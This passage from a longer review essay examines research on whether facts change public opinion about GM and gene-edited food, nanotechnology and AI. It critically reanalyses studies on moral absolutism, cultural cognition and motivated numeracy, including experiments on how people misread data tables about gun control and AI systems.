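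Haidt accepts that a good argument can change people's verdict on Julie and Mark if they have time to think about it. *The Righteous Mind* describes an experiment by Joseph Paxton, Lev Ungar and Joshua Greene, who gave participants either a strong or a weak argument in the couple's defence. When participants answered at once, the quality of the argument made no difference. When they had to wait two minutes, those given the strong argument judged the couple more leniently. This is consistent with the model, because the argument came from someone else. Still, two minutes was enough for the argument to have an effect, even though the intuition against incest is about as strong as any that people have.

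### Opposition whatever the benefits

If opposition to GM food works like the condemnation of Julie and Mark, opponents should remain opposed even if the risks are removed. Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016), in *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, looked for such people in an online survey of 859 Americans. They asked participants whether they opposed genetically engineering plants and animals, and whether they agreed with a ban "no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks".

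Scott and colleagues excluded 56 people who gave contradictory answers and classed 64% of the rest as opponents. Of these opponents, 71% agreed with the statement about prohibition. They made up 46% of everyone counted, and the researchers call them absolutists, meaning people who treat the ban as a rule that holds whatever the consequences.

The absolutists were also the most disgusted. Participants read about someone eating GM tomatoes, apples, tuna or milk, and rated their disgust from 1 to 9. Absolutists averaged 5.5, other opponents 4.4 and supporters 2.6. Absolutists also scored higher on a test, unrelated to GM food, of how easily people feel disgust. This suggests that their disgust at GM food was not just another way of expressing opposition to it. But anger did not distinguish absolutists from other opponents once the researchers accounted for disgust.

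To check whether this was true of every strong moral view, the researchers asked the same questions about fishing in a way that kills dolphins. Anger, but not disgust, distinguished the absolutists on this issue. But 72% of participants counted as absolutists about dolphins, and it is hard to believe that so many Americans would let people go hungry to save even a few dolphins. Some probably agreed with the statement to show that they felt strongly.

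Other surveys give the same impression. At the 2015 workshop, the communication researcher Dominique Brossard reported that only about 10% of Americans consistently chose the most negative answer on biotechnology in food plants. William Hallman, who ran the 2013 survey, said that many people who oppose creating new kinds of plants by genetic modification also favour, in the same survey, creating more nutritious grain for poor countries or trees that clean polluted water, which means their opposition is not absolute.

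### Disgust or danger

The survey also measured how risky participants thought GM food was, and these results support the critics. Scott and colleagues predicted support for legal restrictions from disgust, perceived risks, perceived benefits and trust in the institutions involved. Other things being equal, an increase of one standard deviation in perceived risk was associated with an increase of 0.55 standard deviations in support for restrictions, compared with 0.12 for the same increase in disgust.

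In *No Absolutism Here*, Gray and Schein (2016) reanalysed the data and calculated that, among the supposed absolutists, perceived harm accounted for 30 times as much of the variation in moral judgment as disgust did. The two coefficients above give a similar result for the whole sample, since 0.55 squared is about 21 times 0.12 squared. They concluded that the supposed absolutists were worried about harm and had only agreed to a hypothetical statement. The original team rejected that conclusion.

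This comparison is valid only if disgust has no effect on how risky people think the food is. Scott and colleagues consider that very unlikely, because people who know little about a subject often judge its risks by how they feel about it. When they included the effect of disgust through perceived risk as well as its direct effect, the total rose to 0.34.

Haidt had made the same argument about abortion. People who oppose abortion tend to believe that life begins at conception, and other psychologists had concluded that the belief produces the opposition. Haidt answered that the opposition could just as well produce the belief. Both explanations fit the data. Similarly, a survey taken on one day cannot show whether people fear GM food because it disgusts them or feel disgusted because they think it will make them ill. The figure of 0.34 depends on which direction of influence the researchers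 assumed.

Disgust may not be the emotion behind this opposition. In *What lies beneath?*, Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman (2017) found the same link between the usual disgust test and absolute opposition. But when they separated the feelings the test mixes together, the useful predictor was a tendency to feel creeped out by strange things, which they class as a form of fear. Haidt's model can accommodate this, since fear is as quick as disgust. But fear is a response to danger, so evidence of safety has a better chance of changing it than of changing disgust.

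*Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food “Morally Absolutist”?* (Royzman, Cusimano and colleagues, 2020) challenged the 71% figure most directly. Its five studies examined what people meant when they agreed to a ban whatever the risks and benefits. Most of them had misunderstood the question or could not give a valid answer to it. When the researchers clarified the question and screened out people who could not answer it validly, absolutism fell almost to zero. They also helped opponents imagine a world in which GM food was safe and useful, and most said they would welcome it there.

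The same objection applies to the Julie and Mark studies, but the evidence for it is better here. An opponent asked to suppose that GM food has minor risks may be unable to do so, and may answer based on the risks she believes it has. Her answer is then weak evidence of what she would think if she came to believe that the food was safe.

Royzman and colleagues conclude that people oppose GM food because they expect harm from it and see little value in it, and that this offers a clear way to reduce opposition. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second is less certain because imagining that something is safe is much easier than coming to believe it. Lilley and Wheaton found that hypothetical facts changed people's stated opinions more than real facts did.

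Scott and colleagues tested real arguments in a pilot study with 355 online participants. Some read and rated ten arguments for GM food before answering the questions about absolutism, and others did so afterwards. Absolute opposition was 29% among those who read the arguments first and 35% among those who did not. The researchers correctly treated this difference as statistically unreliable. But with roughly 170 people per group, the result is compatible with anything from a small increase in opposition to a fall of about 16 points, so it is only weak evidence that arguments don't work.

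*Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food* (Inbar, Scott and Rozin, 2025) nevertheless reports even higher figures from representative samples in three countries. It classifies 81% of American opponents, 87% of German opponents and 93% of French opponents as insensitive to consequences. The research is older than its publication date suggests, since the same team presented a comparison of these countries in 2019. The figures are also open to Royzman and colleagues' objection, unless respondents understood the question better this time. But the people who gave absolute answers also cared more about the issue, were less willing to eat the food and were more willing to campaign against it. The question evidently identifies committed opponents, even if it exaggerates their resistance to evidence.

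Jauernig, Uhl and Waldhof (2023), in *Genetically Engineered Foods and Moral Absolutism*, surveyed 636 Germans, asking opponents about a ban regardless of the benefits and supporters about approval regardless of the risks. Opponents gave significantly more absolute answers, so people don't simply agree with any firm statement. However, the supporters' question was harder to accept, because approving a food whatever its risks sounds reckless, while refusing one whatever its benefits sounds cautious. Supporters who rejected the absolute position are therefore not necessarily more open to evidence in general.

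### What opponents know

If opposition comes from expected harm, knowledge might reduce it. Fernbach and colleagues (2019), a team that included Scott, Inbar and Rozin, asked about 500 American adults to rate how strongly they opposed GM food and how well they understood it. The participants then answered 15 true-or-false questions on science, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms. People who were more strongly opposed scored lower on average and rated their own understanding higher.

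The researchers found the same pattern for gene therapy, a treatment that alters a patient's genes, but not for climate change, where opinion follows party lines. In a separate survey in the United States, France and Germany, stronger opponents rated their own knowledge higher in all three countries, but their lower scores were statistically significant only in the United States.

The people with the strongest objections knew least, which seems to support the deficit model. It also seems to support Haidt, because a strong feeling could make people think they understand a subject they have never studied. Opponents' own explanations do not settle the matter. In a follow-up, 73% gave food safety or health as their main reason, and extreme opponents chose it more often than moderate ones. Royzman and colleagues would take that answer at face value, while Haidt might see it as the rider justifying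 a feeling after the fact. Distrust of scientists could also produce the pattern, by making people both oppose genetically modified food and ignore what they learned at school. Fernbach and colleagues measured knowledge and opposition without changing either, so they cannot tell which explanation is right.

### What teaching changes

In *Modifying attitudes about modified foods*, McPhetres, Rutjens and colleagues (2019) changed what people knew about GM technology. They first confirmed, in surveys in the United States, Britain and the Netherlands, that people who knew more about the technology viewed it more favourably, even among people with similar general knowledge of science. In their larger American survey, though, a preference for natural food predicted attitudes more than twice as strongly as knowledge did.

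They then recruited 231 American undergraduates for a five-week experiment and randomly assigned them to two groups. In the middle three weeks, one group took short online lessons on genes, DNA and genetic modification methods, while the other took lessons in the same style on nutrition and metabolism. The researchers deliberately left out any claim that GM food was safe or unsafe, and the videos encouraged students to decide for themselves. These are the averages for the 160 students in the main analysis.

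| | GM lessons, before | GM lessons, after | Nutrition lessons, before | Nutrition lessons, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of GM food (14 questions) | 4.8 | 6.3 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| Favourable attitude | 4.6 | 5.1 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| Perceived risk | 3.7 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Implicit attitude | −0.59 | −0.56 | −0.64 | −0.63 |

Students who learned how genetic modification works came to see it as less risky and to like it more. The researchers assigned the lessons at random, so the lessons are the likely cause. According to a news article from the University of Rochester, where the research took place, 68% of the students who had the GM lessons said afterward that they would definitely eat GM food, compared with 48% of the other group.

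The experiment has limits. The researchers measured attitudes at the end of the course, not months later, the students were earning course credit, and some may have guessed what the lessons were for. But such a large change in reported attitudes after three short lessons is hard to reconcile with the belief that facts make no difference. David Goldston of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had warned the 2015 workshop against that belief, adding that nobody knows in advance which facts will matter.

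A defender of Haidt's model could point to the last row of the table, which shows that the lessons did not affect the implicit test. That test measured how readily students associated GM food, compared with organic food, with pleasant or unpleasant words. In his 2001 paper, Haidt describes people who reason their way to a new judgment and state it sincerely while the old intuition survives underneath. The students might be such people. But because the test was a comparison, a student could decide that GM tomatoes are fine and still find organic ones more appealing. The result would also be the same if some students had only told the researchers what they seemed to want to hear.

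The elephant-and-rider model risks describing these results without explaining them. If the lessons had failed, its supporters could have said that the elephant, or intuition, was too strong. Since the lessons worked, they can say that the intuition was weak or that the lessons triggered a new one. The model explains the results only if it can predict beforehand whose opinions will change. The obvious prediction is that opinions will change less among people who start with a strong dislike of GM food or a strong preference for natural food. McPhetres and colleagues looked for both differences and found neither. They had not designed the experiment to detect them, and 160 students are too few to rule them out, but the one available test does not support the model.

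The students who knew least at the start learned the most. This is encouraging because Fernbach and colleagues had expected the people who most needed education to be the least receptive to it. But the students may not be like those people. A student who knows nothing about GM food is easier to teach than an opponent who knows just as little but thinks she is an expert.

McPhetres and colleagues suspect that their lessons succeeded because the lessons did not try to persuade people. Earlier researchers had told people that GM food was low in risk or listed its benefits, and some of those attempts left opinion more polarised. This explanation is plausible and fits Little and Nunnari's finding that people reason from motives mainly when they are arguing. But the experiment did not test a persuasive version, so it does not show that neutral lessons work better.

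### Gene-edited food

Gene editing offers a new test of the model. Techniques such as CRISPR let scientists change a plant's own DNA at a chosen point, often without adding anything from another species. If people recoil mainly from the mixing of species, they should object less to gene-edited food than to GM food. Asioli (2026), in *Consumer Preferences for Gene‐Edited Foods*, reviewed 74 studies of consumers and found that they generally prefer gene-edited food to GM food, though not for every product. But this doesn't show that they recoil from mixing species, because someone who thinks smaller changes are safer would have the same preference. The review also lists taste, nutrition, price, perceived risk and trust in institutions among the main influences on consumers' choices.

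Feelings about GM food may also carry over to gene-edited crops. IASVN's *Negative GMO Perceptions Could Influence Gene-Edited Crop Acceptance* (2026) describes a survey in southern Ontario by researchers at the University of Toronto and McMaster University. They found people hesitant about both kinds of crop, and linked attitudes toward gene editing to how earlier debates had presented GM food. Cost and other everyday concerns also mattered to respondents.

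In *Public acceptance for genetic engineering techniques*, Selvaggi, Yagi and colleagues tested whether messages about what people value in food could make genetically engineered versions more acceptable. Among 1,000 Italian consumers, the messages influenced both attitudes and willingness to pay across five staple foods. Anyone who names a price is making a trade that an absolutist would refuse, but the average price can rise while a minority still refuses to buy at any price.

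For that minority, some researchers recommend answering the moral objection itself. *Attitudes towards Genome Editing in Farmed Animals* reports on focus groups with 70 people in Germany, the Netherlands, France and Slovenia. According to Faunalytics' summary of the research, *What The Public Thinks About Genome Editing In Farmed Animals*, arguments about harm often fail with people who care about purity and naturalness. The researchers suggest telling these people that many ordinary foods are just as unnatural, because farmers have bred them selectively. Focus groups cannot show whether this would work, but *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral* (Inbar, Scott and Rozin, 2019) reported that opposition does respond to arguments that counter the moral objection. Haidt would say that such an argument gives people a new intuition about what is natural, but it also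 tells them a fact about farming that many may not have known.

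## The nanotechnology experiment: information about an unfamiliar technology

A technology that hardly anyone has heard of gives a cleaner test of how information affects opinion, because most people have no opinion to defend. People asked about gene-edited food, by contrast, can fall back on their feelings about GM food. Nanotechnology was still unfamiliar to most people in the mid-2000s. It involves measuring and making things at the scale of atoms and molecules, where materials often behave differently than they do at normal size. In August 2006, 42% of Americans had heard nothing about it and only one in ten had heard a lot, according to the Wilson Center's *Public Awareness of Nano Grows*.

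The deficit model predicts that people who are unfamiliar with a technology will come to like it as they learn about it. Researchers call this the familiarity hypothesis. It was based on polls in which the few people who knew about nanotechnology were also its main supporters.

### The polls behind the hypothesis

For one of these polls, *Awareness Of And Attitudes Toward Nanotechnology And Federal Regulatory Agencies* (2007), Peter D. Hart Research Associates asked 1,014 American adults whether the benefits of nanotechnology would outweigh its risks, or the reverse. The pollsters then read them a short description of both and asked again. The table leaves out people who were unsure or thought the two would be about equal.

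| Had heard about nanotechnology | More benefit, before | More benefit, after | More risk, before | More risk, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lot | 51% | 57% | 8% | 8% |
| Some | 42% | 48% | 7% | 11% |
| Just a little | 17% | 29% | 8% | 20% |
| Nothing | 3% | 17% | 4% | 31% |

The 2006 poll contained evidence both for and against the familiarity hypothesis. It had the same pattern as the first column, which seems to show that knowledge produces approval, and the Wilson Center took this as support for experts who wanted open discussion and more information. But among people who had heard nothing about nanotechnology, three quarters were unsure and only 4% expected more risk than benefit. After they heard the description, the share expecting more risk rose to 31%, while the share expecting more benefit rose only to 17%.

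That evidence has two weaknesses. The pollsters questioned the same people twice within a few minutes, and some may have changed their answers to seem open-minded. The respondents also heard about the risks last. An experiment in December 2006 avoided both problems by comparing separate groups and varying the order of the information.

### Two scales for cultural worldviews

In *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008) compared the familiarity hypothesis with a rival they called cultural cognition, the tendency to form beliefs about an activity's risks and benefits that fit one's moral view of it. They argue that people find it easier to believe that behaviour they admire is good for society than to believe that it is dangerous. People also tend to trust those who share their values, and may lose friends by disagreeing with them.

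The researchers measured values on two scales based on the work of the anthropologist Mary Douglas. One runs from hierarchical to egalitarian. People at the hierarchical end prefer a society that distributes resources, opportunities and duties according to fixed differences such as sex, race and class, while egalitarians don't want those differences to matter. People score as more hierarchical if they agree that the women's rights movement has gone too far, and as more egalitarian if they want wealth spread more equally.

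The other scale runs from individualist to communitarian. Individualists think people should look after themselves without interference, while communitarians think society should meet its members' basic needs and may put common interests first. In one item, respondents judge whether free markets meet people's needs better than government programmes do.

The researchers divided people into four groups by splitting each scale at the middle score. Two of the groups were hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians. An "individualist" here is anyone in the more individualistic half of the sample, not necessarily someone with a firm philosophy.

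Kahan and colleagues expected individualists to play down the risks of a technology because admitting them would justify restrictions on business. They expected hierarchists to do so because warnings about technology challenge the people in charge. Egalitarians and communitarians should be more willing to believe the warnings, since they associate industry with inequality and selfishness. If so, giving these groups the same information about nanotechnology should make them disagree more about its risks.

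### What two paragraphs changed

The experiment involved about 1,850 American adults from an online panel. About 1,500 read only a neutral definition of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so also read one paragraph on benefits and one on risks, adapted from the Hart poll. The benefits included faster computers, food containers that kill bacteria, new medical treatments and cheaper energy. The risks included harm from breathing in some of the materials, damage to the environment and invisible monitoring devices. The description of risks came with a warning that research was not yet conclusive.

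Everyone then judged whether benefits or risks would be greater, on a scale from 1 (risks greatly outweigh benefits) to 4 (benefits greatly outweigh risks). Among those who had read only the definition, 81% had previously heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, yet 89% gave an opinion.

*Affect, Values, and Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, an earlier paper by Kahan, Slovic and colleagues on the same experiment, found that the best predictor of these instant opinions was whether nanotechnology made people feel good or bad. Including that feeling raised the explained share of variation in opinions from 18% to 29%. Haidt's model would predict this. But when people know almost nothing about a technology, how it makes them feel and whether it will do more good than harm may be nearly the same question.

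The averages for each group were as follows.

| | Definition only | Definition, benefits and risks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 | −0.01 |
| Hierarchists | 2.64 | 2.72 | +0.08 |
| Egalitarians | 2.67 | 2.58 | −0.09 |
| Individualists | 2.62 | 2.73 | +0.11 |
| Communitarians | 2.70 | 2.54 | −0.16 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 | +0.16 |
| Hierarchical communitarians | 2.63 | 2.47 | −0.16 |
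| Egalitarian individualists | 2.56 | 2.60 | +0.04 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 | −0.16 |

Information did not change the average opinion of nanotechnology. The researchers calculated that they had a better than 90% chance of detecting even a small overall effect. Information did make people more willing to take a side, as the share with no opinion fell from 11% to 5%. The Pew Charitable Trusts' press release on the findings, *Nanotechnology* (2008), was subtitled "To Know It Is Not Necessarily To Love It", which fairly describes the average.

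The claim about worldviews has weaker support. *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), the journal version, presents the results as strong evidence that cultural cognition will shape public attitudes. But the shifts are small, since the scale spans three points and a shift of 0.16 is about a twentieth of that. After reading the two paragraphs, hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians were only 0.24 points apart, and both averages were slightly on the side of benefit.

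The informed group was also small, with only 350people split four ways, or fewer than 90 per group if the groups were about equal. Assuming a standard deviation of 0.9, which is plausible for a four-point question, chance could easily move a group's average by nearly 0.2 in either direction, so none of the four shifts is convincing by itself. Hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians moved in opposite directions, a relative change of 0.32, which is better evidence.

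Kahan and colleagues tested these relative changes with one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. The choice is defensible because they had predicted the directions in advance, but it makes significance easier to reach by halving the p-value, the probability of getting a difference at least as large if there is no real effect. The contrast between hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians was significant at the 5% level, equivalent to 10% in a two-tailed test. The contrast between all hierarchists and all egalitarians was significant only at the 10% level, equivalent to 20%. The researchers also compared people by race, sex, party and ideology, and making more comparisons increases the probability that some will be significant by chance.

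Democrats' and Republicans' views did not diverge by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.11). Kahan and colleagues mistakenly wrote that this effect was 89% likely to be real. A p-value of 0.11 means that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 11% of the time. How likely the effect is to be real also depends on how likely it was before the experiment.

The pattern in the table doesn't quite fit the theory either. Both communitarian groups fell by the same amount, and the hierarchical communitarians ended up the most worried, although their belief in hierarchy should have made them less worried. Nearly all the movement follows the individualist–communitarian scale. If the experiment detected a real cultural difference, it was mainly between people who want less government and people who want more.

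Even if the difference is real, it need not come from bias. Whether benefits outweigh risks is partly a factual question about what will happen and partly a question of what matters. Two readers could agree on how likely nanotechnology is to produce better sunscreen and invisible surveillance, and still disagree about the balance because one cares more about surveillance. Kahan and colleagues argue that rational weighing of risks cannot explain why people with different values reach different conclusions about whether a technology is risky. But they asked participants to weigh risks against benefits, so different values alone could produce different answers.

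### Why people who knew about nanotechnology liked it

Although the two paragraphs did not raise support overall, people who already knew about nanotechnology were much more favourable to it. Among people who read only the definition, 81% of those who had heard "some" or "a lot" about nanotechnology expected more benefit than risk, compared with 47% of those who had heard little or nothing.

If learning had caused that difference, giving the unfamiliar group information should have made them more favourable. Their average was 2.51 without the two paragraphs and 2.50 or 2.51 with them, depending on rounding. The familiar group's average was 3.23 without them and 3.11 with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

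Kahan and colleagues found that people familiar with nanotechnology were also less worried about private gun ownership, mad cow disease, nuclear power, GM food, the internet, pornography and gay marriage. Reading about nanotechnology would not make someone less worried about mad cow disease, so some other characteristic probably made these people both more relaxed about risks in general and more inclined to read about new technology.

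The researchers proposed individualism as part of the answer. The Cultural Cognition Project, their research group at Yale, goes further and states that a pro-technology cultural predisposition "strongly predicts" familiarity. The results do not bear that out. The researchers used their statistical model to estimate how likely different people were to have heard some or a lot about nanotechnology:

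| Person | Estimated chance of being familiar |
|---|---|
| African American, otherwise average | 10% |
| White communitarian | 15% |
| White individualist | 18% |
| White individualist with a bachelor's degree | 29% |
| White individualist woman with a PhD | 41% |
| White individualist man with a PhD | 63% |

Individualism poorly explains why familiarity with nanotechnology and approval of it go together. To do so, it would have to make people both better informed and more favourable. Being individualist rather than communitarian adds only three percentage points to familiarity, far less than education or sex. Among people who read only the definition, individualists were slightly less favourable than communitarians.

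Being male is a better candidate for the characteristic that explains both familiarity and approval, since men were more likely to have heard of nanotechnology and also rated it higher (2.81, against 2.50 for women). But in the earlier paper, familiarity still predicted approval after the researchers controlled for sex, race, education, income and worldview, and they rightly called this a mystery. The missing characteristic may be an interest in science and gadgets, which they did not measure.

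Kahan and colleagues were also right that the polls could not show that learning about a technology makes people like it more. Comparisons between people who know a lot about AI and people who know little have the same problem. But the nanotechnology experiment does not show that learning has no effect. Participants read only two paragraphs, one on benefits and one on dangers, which is closer to what a newspaper reader gets than to an education. When McPhetres and colleagues gave students three weeks of lessons on how genetic modification works, the students became more favourable towards it.

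### Changing the advocate and the application

The same team ran a second study in the summer of 2007 with about 1,600 people. In the first part, half of about 800 participants read only a description of nanotechnology, and the other half also read one argument for suspending its development and one for continuing it. *Biased Assimilation, Polarization, and Cultural Credibility* (Braman, Kahan and colleagues, 2008) reports that the arguments again divided people by worldview. The second result makes chance a less likely explanation of the first, but it is not an independent replication.

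In the second part, the researchers attributed the arguments to fictional policy experts whose values participants could recognise. When an expert who shared the participant's values took the side that people with those values usually take, and an expert with opposing values took the other, the groups divided further. When the experts swapped sides, the groups did too, and individualists became more worried about nanotechnology than egalitarians and communitarians. When the experts' positions were not consistently related to their values, the division disappeared.

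Changing the speaker reversed people's conclusions, which should not have happened if they were determined to protect a belief that industry is safe or that it is dangerous. The results are consistent with people knowing little about a subject and following whoever they trust. That may be sensible, like the sceptic ignoring an inspector who passes every reactor, but shared politics is a poor guide to whether a speaker understands nanomaterials. This is the most useful result of the series for communicators because it suggests that experts with varied values should present the evidence.

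*Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (Kahan and Rejeski, 2009) describes a third study, in which researchers emphasised different applications of nanotechnology. When they emphasised consumer goods, individualists saw more benefit, and egalitarians and communitarians saw more risk. When they emphasised monitoring pollution, the pattern reversed. The team hoped that a profitable technology for cleaning up the environment would please everyone, but it did not. Emphasising that nanotechnology could protect people from arsenic in groundwater or biological weapons even made it seem more dangerous, perhaps because people's fear of those threats carried over to the technology.

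Support also depended on how the technology would be used in a poll on synthetic biology, which involves designing and building biological systems. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology and Synthetic Biology* (2009), over half of respondents supported using it to develop better biofuels, even after hearing about the potential risks and benefits. Two thirds wanted regulation. People can want a technology both developed and regulated, which a single question about whether its benefits outweigh its risks doesn't capture.

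Kahan and Rejeski warned that nanotechnology was "poised to go down the same path" as nuclear power and genetically modified organisms. They also acknowledged that laboratory experiments with fictional experts could not directly provide a communication strategy. So far, nanotechnology has not become a political fight on that scale. The experiments showed that people could divide over it if advocates on each side gave them a reason to, but most people have never had to take a side.

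### Arguments with and without facts

Kahan and colleagues gave people facts and arguments mixed together. James Druckman and Toby Bolsen had separated the two in experiments for *Framing, Motivated Reasoning, and Opinions about Emergent Technologies* (2011), which tested whether an argument about a new technology is more persuasive when it includes a fact.

One technology the researchers studied was carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon that could make solar cells more efficient but might also harm health. Some participants read an argument that told them which issue mattered most, such as the cost and availability of energy. Others read a version that also cited a research finding on that issue. The arguments influenced opinion, but adding the findings did little to make them more persuasive. Knowing more facts about science also had no greater influence on people's opinions than their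 values and other background characteristics did. Apparently, once people's attention was directed to energy or health, they could work out for themselves whether that issue counted for or against the technology.

Druckman and Bolsen also tested how people respond to new information once they have formed an opinion. About ten days after first asking participants about GM food, they gave them positive information about fighting disease, negative information about possible long-term effects on health, and neutral information about economic consequences. People who had started out favourable thought the positive information was sound, dismissed the negative information and took the neutral information as a sign of benefits. People who had started out unfavourable did the opposite.

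As in the capital punishment experiment, prior beliefs alone could explain these ratings, but they explain less well how another group responded. Druckman and Bolsen encouraged this group to consider every perspective and told them they would have to explain their assessments. These participants judged all three kinds of information to be relevant and valid. The instructions gave them no new facts about GM food, so their priors should have been much the same as the other participants'. The instructions changed how they approached the evidence, as Kunda's account of accuracy goals would predict.

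## Reading the same table: gun control and the performance of AI systems

Druckman and Bolsen asked people whether information about GM food was sound, which is partly a matter of opinion. A table of figures has a right answer, so researchers can count how many people misread it and check whether their mistakes suit their views. Two German political scientists, Hemesath and Tepe (2025), in *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, used this method to study opinions of AI. One of their tables gave invented results of safety tests on two types of car:

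| | Test drives without a safety-critical incident | Test drives with one |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional cars | 223 | 75 |
| Self-driving cars | 107 | 21 |

Participants had to choose the more reliable type of car. The self-driving cars were more reliable in this test, completing 107 of their 128 drives (84%) without an incident, compared with 223 of 298 (75%) for the conventional cars. The largest number in the table is the conventional cars' 223 drives without an incident, more than twice the self-driving cars' total, but the conventional cars also made more than twice as many drives.

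A correct answer does not prove that someone worked out the percentages. People who compare only the successes, 223 and 107, will get the wrong answer, but those who compare only the incidents, 75 and 21, will get the right one without understanding the table.

### Skin cream and gun control

The four numbers come from an earlier American experiment. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, showed them to 1,111 adults in 2013. The researchers told some participants that the numbers came from a trial of a new skin cream and showed how many patients' rashes got better or worse with and without it. For the others, the same table showed how many cities had seen crime fall or rise, with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. The researchers also swapped the column headings for some participants, so the same numbers could count for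 or against the cream or the ban.

Participants also took a short test of numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers. If people disagree about evidence because they cannot follow it, as the deficit model implies, the most numerate should agree about the table whatever its label. Kahan and colleagues expected the opposite. They argue that one citizen's opinion of gun control has no effect on crime, but she can lose friends and standing by holding an opinion her group rejects. She therefore has an incentive to reach the conclusion her group favours, and being good with numbers helps her do it.

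Of all participants, 59% got the puzzle wrong. When the table was about skin cream, politics made no difference. Even the more numerate half were right only 48% of the time, though about three quarters of the most numerate tenth were right. When the table was about gun control, only 57% of the most numerate tenth were right. Liberal Democrats did better when the correct answer was that the ban reduced crime, and conservative Republicans did better when the correct answer was that it increased crime.

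This political gap was larger among more numerate people. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how much more likely partisans were to read the table correctly if they would welcome the right answer than if they would not. The difference was 25 percentage points among people who had answered three numeracy questions correctly and 45 points among those who had answered seven correctly.

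Kahan and colleagues explain this by how people respond to their first impression of the numbers, which are chosen to suggest the wrong answer at a glance. Participants who like that answer have no reason to look further. Those who dislike it look again, and the numerate ones find the mistake. In the model, high numeracy made conservatives 21 percentage points more likely to find the right answer when they liked it, and liberals 32 points more likely. When they disliked the right answer, the increases were only 3 and 11 points. Numeracy did not make either side less accurate, but the gap grew because numerate people mostly corrected the mistakes they disliked.

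The explanation is clever, but the estimates behind it are imprecise. The advantages of 3 and 11 points have margins of error of 16 and 20 points respectively, so numeracy may have helped considerably with unwelcome answers too. The extra 20 points of division among the numerate have a margin of 16. Only about a tenth of the sample answered seven or more numeracy questions correctly, so roughly 55 such people saw a gun control table, divided between two political sides and two versions. The model uses everyone's answers, but few of them come from highly numerate people.

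### Repeating the experiment

Persson and colleagues repeated the experiment with 3,000 participants in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021). In a preregistered study, researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance, so they cannot later choose whichever analysis gives the most striking result. Yu and Opfer report in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* (2024) that Persson and colleagues did not find that numeracy generally increased the political gap. They did find the gap itself, and Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues, in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (2025), list their study among several in which people read the table better when the right answer suited their politics.

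Most other attempts have had similar results. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, gave 746 Western Europeans a version about immigration and compared people with different cultural worldviews. They too found a bias towards welcome answers, but it was no larger among the highly numerate. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, counted one independent team that had reproduced the original finding, in Australia, six that had failed to, and three with mixed results, including Persson and colleagues.

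The original researchers replied that small or unrepresentative samples might explain the failures. *Key Insight* (2017), a guest post on the Cultural Cognition Project's website, also questioned whether one early failure was a convincing replication. To address these objections, Stagnaro and colleagues recruited 2,355 people from a panel built to represent the American population, which one of the original researchers had first confirmed was suitable. Each participant read a table, with the original numbers, on gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes.

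People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their political identity. More numerate people were more accurate, and their advantage was just as large when the answer was unwelcome as when it was welcome. On gun control, the subject of the original experiment, the less numerate half was more biased, with a bias of 19 points compared with 2 for the more numerate half, but there were fewer people per topic, so this difference could be due to chance.

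The finding of bias has therefore held up much better than the claim that numeracy makes the bias worse. The bias is also much smaller than the 25 and 45 points reported in the original study, partly because those figures compared fairly committed partisans.

As with the reactor inspection, such a bias could come from what people already believe rather than what they want. Stagnaro and colleagues tested this by asking participants for their view on the topic before showing them the table. Controlling for those views reduced the effect of political identity only from 9.3 points to 8.1. Prior views had a separate effect of about 6 points. A single question is a crude measure of belief, so some of the 8.1 points may still reflect prior beliefs, but the result is reasonable evidence that loyalty also matters.

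Yu and Opfer drew a different conclusion from their own replication with 1,000 Americans. Numeracy increased the gap between people whose prior opinion agreed with the table and people whose opinion did not, but it did not increase the gap between liberals and conservatives. The same thing happened with the skin cream, which 57% of participants had expected to make rashes worse. People do not risk losing friends over their opinion of a rash cream, so protecting an identity cannot explain that result. However, the researchers had not planned this analysis, and participants were right only half the time, no better than chance. Stagnaro and colleagues looked for the same pattern in their larger and more representative sample and did not find it.

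### How Germans read evidence about AI

AI is a useful contrast with gun control because opinion on it has been less partisan. Hemesath and Tepe cite earlier research in which whether people leaned left or right explained little about how they wanted governments to regulate AI. If people misread tables only out of party loyalty, they should have little trouble with tables about AI.

Hemesath and Tepe ran two preregistered experiments with German adults. In the first, 1,692 people read a table showing how many residents were satisfied when clerks processed their parking permit applications and how many were satisfied when an AI system did. In the second, 2,464 people read the table about cars and another about prisoners, which compared how well psychiatric experts and an AI program predicted whether a prisoner would commit another serious crime after early release. The researchers had to drop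 a fourth table, on detecting tumours in medical images, because they had accidentally reversed some of its labels.

Each table came in four versions. Two named the AI system and its conventional alternative, and two used neutral labels, such as "Municipality A" and "Municipality B". The researchers reversed the numbers within each pair, so AI did better in one of the versions that named it and worse in the other. The neutral versions served as the control, because if enthusiasts for AI were simply better at arithmetic than sceptics, they would do better on those too.

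Before seeing any table, participants rated statements about AI's usefulness and dangers, and about the excitement and discomfort it caused. They also said whether the government should regulate AI more strictly. The researchers scored how well the right answer suited each person's attitude. The table compares people at the two ends of that score with people who read neutral labels.

| Use of AI | Correct answers overall | When the answer strongly suited the person's attitude to AI | When it strongly contradicted it |
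|---|---|---|---|
| Parking permits | 52% | About 20 points more likely to be right | Over 20 points less likely |
| Self-driving cars | 66% | More likely, by a similar amount | Less likely, by a similar amount |
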